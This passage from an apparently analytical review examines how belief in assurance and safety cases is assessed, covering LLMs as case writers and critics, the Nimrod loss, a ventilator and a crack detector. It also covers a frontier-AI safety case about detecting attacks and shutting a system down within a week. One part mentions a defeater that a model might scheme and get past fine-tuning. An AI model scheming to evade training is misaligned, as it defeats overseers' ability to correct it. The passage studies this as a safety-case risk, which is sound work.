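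*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) reviews 14 works, only eight of which describe a test of whether the proposed use was effective. In four of the 14, researchers quizzed a model about notation, asking, for example, whether a parent element can have several children. The answers are in online manuals, and a model could know them without being able to argue that an aircraft is safe.

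Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers published before the models' training data was collected, so a model might have memorized them. The examples were also small and academic, with little of the detail that real certification requires. Even a perfect match would show only that a model can write an argument like the published one, which may itself be poor. They conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that would extend to a full safety argument in any field.

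Their criticism of the tests is strong, and it applies to newer models as long as researchers keep testing them in the same way. Their more general argument is weaker. They describe language models as repeating patterns from their training data without any grasp of principles, and expect them to struggle with unusual cases. This view was already disputed in 2025 and is not a safe assumption about the far more capable models of late 2026.

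Some newer work is closer to industrial practice. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) uses language models to write cases for compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The models are agents that retrieve documents while they write. This makes it easier to cite real evidence, but someone still has to check that each document supports the claim it is cited for.

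### Language models as critics

Using a model to find doubts about an argument seems safer than using it to write the argument, because a person can ignore a bad suggestion. In one experiment that Graydon and Lehman describe, a model looked for defeaters (reasons for doubt) to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. It fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had listed. This is encouraging, though the model may have seen the published argument before. The score also doesn't count valid doubts that people missed, which a safety engineer would most want to find.

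The alternative is to ask experts to judge each suggestion. In 2024, Viger and colleagues had two safety experts review defeaters generated by one of OpenAI's GPT models. According to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), the two experts had a low level of agreement. This is rare direct evidence on whether experts agree, but it comes from only two people, who judged individual defeaters rather than belief in a whole case.

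*Automating Quality Assessment* proposes replacing such reviews with a classifier that uses BERT, a language model from 2018, to rate defeaters for an adaptive cruise control system and the Large Hadron Collider. A classifier can rate defeaters more consistently than people, but if experts cannot agree on which defeaters are good, its ratings may only reproduce one side's opinion.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review the whole arguments of four published cases, for systems such as a drug infusion pump and Baidu's self-driving software. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. They applied four criteria from the GSN standard, which cover whether the argument is understandable, correctly drawn, clearly expressed and convincing. The models produced 960 reviews across three styles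 of prompt, with five runs of each.

Each review included a score from 1 for a perfect case to 5 for a completely flawed one. The average scores all lay between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models hardly agreed about individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance, and got values from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when most scores are close together, because it treats 2 and 3 as no more alike than 1 and 5. Even so, a good score from one of these models gave a developer little reason to expect a good score from another.

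The written comments were more useful than the scores. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the infusion pump's case had no argument or evidence for its claim that overdoses had been dealt with, and it suggested suitable tests. Other comments referred to parts of the argument that did not exist, or left out duplicate labels that the model had been prompted to list. An ordinary program can find duplicate labels without mistakes, so it should do that part of a review instead of a language model.

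The prompt also made a large difference. A single co-author, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague, rated how informative all 960 reviews were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The averages were between 2.65 and 3.65 with a simple prompt, and between 1.10 and 2.05 with prompts that told the model to name each problem, explain it and suggest a solution. Part of this improvement may just be that the models followed the requested format. There was no full list of the flaws in each case, so the study cannot show what share of them the models found. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

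Newer models may well do better, but repeated reviews from one model would still share its blind spots, so an assessor should not count them as independent evidence.

People may also lose insights when they no longer do the work themselves. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from those who produce them despite struggling. A tool that removes the struggle would harm the first group and help the second. Diemert, who has written several cases for critical systems, belongs at least partly to the first group and reports that the tedious work produced insights every time. Graydon and Lehman likewise think the hard part is the thinking, and that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and one that people may do badly.

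They recommend testing the complete system of people and tools, and comparing it with simpler alternatives such as a checklist of common defeaters. The experiment with planted flaws could also be used for this comparison, with one group of engineers reviewing the case unaided, another using a checklist and a third using a current language model. If the third group found the most flaws in the same time, that would be better evidence for the tool than any resemblance to a published argument. Engineers now have to justify using AI in this work, but Bloomfield expects that they may eventually have to justify not using it.

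## Case reports of belief assessed on whole systems

The safety case for the Nimrod MR2, a British reconnaissance aircraft, took nearly four years to produce, cost over £400,000 and was completed in March 2005. Eighteen months later, leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe aboard one of the aircraft over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In extracts quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, he called the safety case "riddled with errors" and wrote that it had missed the key dangers.

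Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, traced the causes of the fire back over 30 years. Poor design and later modifications meant that fuel could reach a pipe at about 400 degrees. People got used to fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and from the late 1990s the air force flew the ageing aircraft more heavily. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the safety case to the manufacturer and assumed it could then relax, and Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety".

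Any belief value calculated from this case would mostly have reflected what its writers already believed. If they would have concluded that the aircraft was safe whether or not it was, their conclusion was equally likely either way, so the ratio in Good's confirmation measure is 1 and the conclusion should not change anyone's belief. No rule for combining values higher in the argument can correct for this.

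The 30-year flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If such a fire destroyed one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average, the chance of a 30-year period without such a loss would still be about 37%. Even that figure assumes a constant risk, but the aircraft were getting older and being used more heavily.

A calculation might still have drawn attention to unfinished work. The manufacturer left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that caused the fire, according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. A method that treats an unassessed hazard as uncertain and passes the lowest value upwards would have left the top claim uncertain too. But that warning would disappear once somebody filled the gap with a reassuring judgement. Army Technology reports that Baber,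 who led the military project team, said the team's hazard analysis had graded the explosion "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

There had been leaks for decades, and the hot pipe was in the same compartment as the fuel couplings. These facts are stronger evidence against that grade than the crash alone, which does not prove it wrong because improbable events sometimes happen. Investigating the causes of an outcome can therefore provide more evidence about a belief value than the outcome itself.

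### Withdrawing an AI system within a week

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a frontier-AI argument. They started from the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues and expanded its branch about novel attacks. Their parent claim is that the developer will detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Each of its three subclaims has a belief value based on the evidence and a sideclaim. One such sideclaim is that a test of the shutdown procedure represents real conditions.

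| Subclaim | Belief from evidence | Belief in sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision: staff update the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal: the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Barrett and colleagues made up the six inputs to illustrate the method, so the results are not evidence of how quickly any real developer would act.

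The doubts in the three subclaims are 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44, which add up to 1.15. Since doubt cannot exceed 1, the sum-of-doubts rule gives a belief of 0. This means that the three values alone don't guarantee any belief in the parent claim, because the three failures could between them cover every possible case if they rarely happened together. Withdrawal within a week could still be possible. Multiplying the three beliefs instead gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 21.8%. Barrett and colleagues got 17% because they also included a sideclaim, believed at 0.8, that no time is lost between the stages.

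Bloomfield and Rushby later judged the product to be exact for this argument because of how the subclaims are worded. Revision must happen within five days of detection, and removal within one day of the safety case failing. They therefore read 0.81 as the chance of timely revision given detection, and 0.56 as the chance of timely removal given both earlier stages. Multiplying such values follows the conditional-chain rule, which does not require independence.

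That reading is reasonable, but Barrett and colleagues used the product on the assumption that the subclaims were independent, then warned that they probably were not, because the same budget and staff might serve all three stages. The difference doesn't matter when the numbers are invented, but an expert giving real ones has to know whether to estimate the probability of timely removal overall or the probability of timely removal if the first two stages went well.

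The product is also exact only for the claim that all three stages finish on time. The parent claim allows seven days in total, so it could still hold if detection took two days and revision took three. Even if every input is right, 21.8% is therefore only a minimum for the parent claim, assuming no time is lost between stages.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated that each of the seven inputs (three from evidence and four sideclaims) would need a value of about 99.3%, under either rule, for belief in the parent claim to reach 95%. An argument with 100 such inputs would need about 99.95% for each. They doubted that anyone could justify such values for predictions about executives' decisions or attackers' methods, and expected that belief in a complete version of the case could easily fall to zero.

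They concluded that a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be the most realistic goal. They also suggested stating the probability in the claim itself, for example as a limit on the chance of damage costing more than a stated sum. Engineers would then have to argue for that figure with methods suited to the system, instead of applying a general formula to the finished argument.

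Barrett and colleagues still considered the numbers useful for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to investigate first. One doubt was about detection, because attacks have sometimes gone undetected for weeks. Another was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Dispelling the doubt about detection would raise belief in the parent claim from 0.17 to 0.25, while dispelling the one about managers would raise it only to 0.20. Barrett and colleagues scored each doubt by adding this gain to the probability that the doubt is justified, then dividing the sum by the effort needed to investigate it. The doubt about detection scored 1.38 and the one about managers 0.85.

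The gains hardly affect those scores, because they are only 0.08 and 0.03, while the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65. Without the gains, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of weights matters. Here, equal weights leave the belief calculation with almost no effect on the score.

### A panel of simulated experts

Real inputs would have to come from elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining belief values from people. One such procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no access to a panel of experts, so they simulated one with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each instance played a role such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if its estimates were close together.

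They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that dated from after the model's training data and whose answers were already known. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. That is, its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. However, good calibration doesn't require much insight. If 30% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

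The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack template was justified. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the other, that a model might scheme and get past fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the estimates typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because outsiders can reproduce the estimates. But repeating a question to the same model does not reveal errors that all its instances share. The test on Metaculus questions is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the defeater estimates. A forecasting question has a closing date and a definite answer, but a defeater such as "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has neither, so it is unclear what event the 69% refers to. The model's knowledge also ended in October 2023, so the 19% could not reflect later experiments on scheming.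 Barrett and colleagues expected human experts to remain necessary for the time being, perhaps with help from such models.

### A ventilator with changing evidence

Diemert applied Certus, the language of verbal belief levels, to a larger argument that changes over time. The argument is about gVent, a medical ventilator that a group at the University of British Columbia designed during the COVID-19 pandemic. It pressurises air with gravity instead of a compressor so that it could be built quickly from common parts. The project produced a prototype and ended in 2022. Critical Systems Labs, Diemert's employer, later published a safety case for the control software, which Diemert did not write.

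The full argument has 445 nodes. Diemert used the part about one hazard, sustained excess pressure at the patient's airway. That part had 155 nodes at the first release and 164 after a later revision. Of the 66 rules in the assessment, 33 were the default (FUSE), 19 were other ready-made macros, most commonly versions of MIN, and 14 were custom rules.

When Diemert assessed the argument as published, belief in the top claim was too low for release. This result was sensible for an unfinished prototype and probably the most realistic in the study. To continue the demonstration, Diemert imagined further evidence, including unit tests, a code inspection and bench tests, and made up belief levels for all the evidence. The field reports are also fictitious.

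Diemert required at least "high" belief in the top claim for the ventilator to enter or stay in use. In the imagined history, belief moved like this:

| Situation | Belief in the top claim |
|---|---|
| All evidence available before the first release | High |
| One memory failure in 108,000 hours of use | Skeptical |
| Software repaired, but no new system test report | Reject |
| Software repaired, but no new code inspection report | Uncertain |
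| All evidence updated | High |
| One over-voltage event in 108,000 hours of use | Skeptical |

After the memory failure, the imagined team tells hospitals to stop using the ventilator or restart it every 24 hours. The engineers repair the software and add an argument that the fault can't recur, but they can't release the new version until they repeat the missing checks.

The study shows that a change far down in a fairly large argument can reach the top, but this depends on the choice of rules. Several steps near the top use MIN, which passes a low value straight through, whereas a series of averages would have diluted it. MIN also limits the first result, because Diemert left out the hardware branch and assigned it "high". The top claim therefore could not have been higher than "high", which was exactly the level required for release.

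The indicators are less informative than they appear in the table. A memory failure rate above one per million hours triggers a warning. With 100 ventilators in use half the time, the fleet would need more than two years to accumulate a million hours, so a single failure before then triggers at least a warning. An absence of failures is weak evidence at first. Even if the true rate were ten per million hours, the threshold for "danger", the first 45-day report would have a 58% chance of showing no failures. Yet Diemert's rule treats an indicator with no events as favorable evidence and rates the memory defeater "very opposed" before anyone has used the ventilator.

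Diemert also resets the memory indicator to zero after the repair, on the grounds that the engineers have fixed the problem. This assumes the repair worked, which the next months of monitoring are meant to test. A more cautious rule would keep belief below "high" until the new version had run long enough to show that a repeat of the old failure rate was unlikely.

The assessment took about four hours and required 144 decisions, close to the 123 that Diemert's workload model had predicted. This supports the model's estimate of the number of decisions but not its estimate of total time, because the levels were made up and nobody had to read and judge real reports to assign them.

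### A crack detector without numbers

Hafver and colleagues, mostly at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, applied their three marks (true, uncertain and false) to the machine-learning crack detector mentioned earlier. The tool matches experts on a set of test images, but the top claim is about how it compares with an expert who inspects the structure up close.

That step needs a sideclaim that experts' performance on images represents their performance in person. Under the rule Hafver and colleagues use, the parent claim gets the same mark as the subclaim if the sideclaim is true, and is marked uncertain otherwise.

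They mark the result on the test images as true because it is clear and statistically valid, and they trust the people and methods behind it. They also accept the assumption that the photographs will cover at least the areas an inspector would visit, since someone can check this on each job. But nobody knows whether experts would find more cracks in person, so the sideclaim and the top claim are both uncertain.

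Given this result, the next experiment should have experts inspect some structures in person and then look at photographs of the same structures, so that the developers can compare the two counts. Testing the tool on more images would not help, however well it did on them.

Hafver and colleagues also give a probability version of their rule, though they advise against using it:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

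C is the parent claim, A the subclaim and B the sideclaim. The formula gives the parent claim a probability of 0.5 if the sideclaim is false. Suppose belief in the subclaim, the test result, is 0.95, and belief in the sideclaim, that the images are representative, is 0.5. The formula then gives 0.725, while Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication by the sideclaim gives 0.475. A manager might release the tool at 0.725 and reject it at 0.475, although the values differ only because multiplication gives the parent claim a probability of 0, not 0.5, when the sideclaim is false. Using the mark "uncertain" avoids having to choose between the two values.

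The mark does not show whether a gap is trivial or fatal, so the writer has to put that difference into the claim, for example by stating how many cracks the tool may miss compared with an expert. The example is also only a first version of a case, and Hafver and colleagues chose some of its marks for the demonstration.

### Comparing belief with what happened

The AI, ventilator and crack-detector examples do not show whether their final belief values were right, because the AI argument is hypothetical, the ventilator never went into use, and the crack-detector paper does not report how the tool performed in service. In each example, the people demonstrating the method also chose the inputs, so the examples do not show whether other assessors would agree. The Nimrod's outcome is known, but the only recorded judgement to compare it with is the word "improbable". The 100 forecasting questions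 come closest to a proper comparison, but they had nothing to do with safety cases.

Even a real outcome would be weak evidence about the accuracy of a single belief value. Suppose one assessor believes a claim at 0.93 and another at 0.60. If the claim turns out to be true, the first assessor gave that result only 1.55 times the probability that the second did. If ten independent claims with these values all turn out to be true, the ratio is about 80. A company therefore needs many claims to find out which assessor to trust, but a safety case has only one top claim, which may take decades to settle.

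Claims lower in the argument can be settled much sooner. The ventilator's engineers could have recorded how strongly they believed that the device would have no memory failures in its first 90 days, or that an independent inspection would find no serious faults in the code. After a few projects, they could count how many of the claims they had believed at around 0.9 were true. They would have to record the values before seeing the results and include abandoned projects. This would show whether they are overconfident about ordinary failures, but they could still be badly wrong about rare catastrophes.
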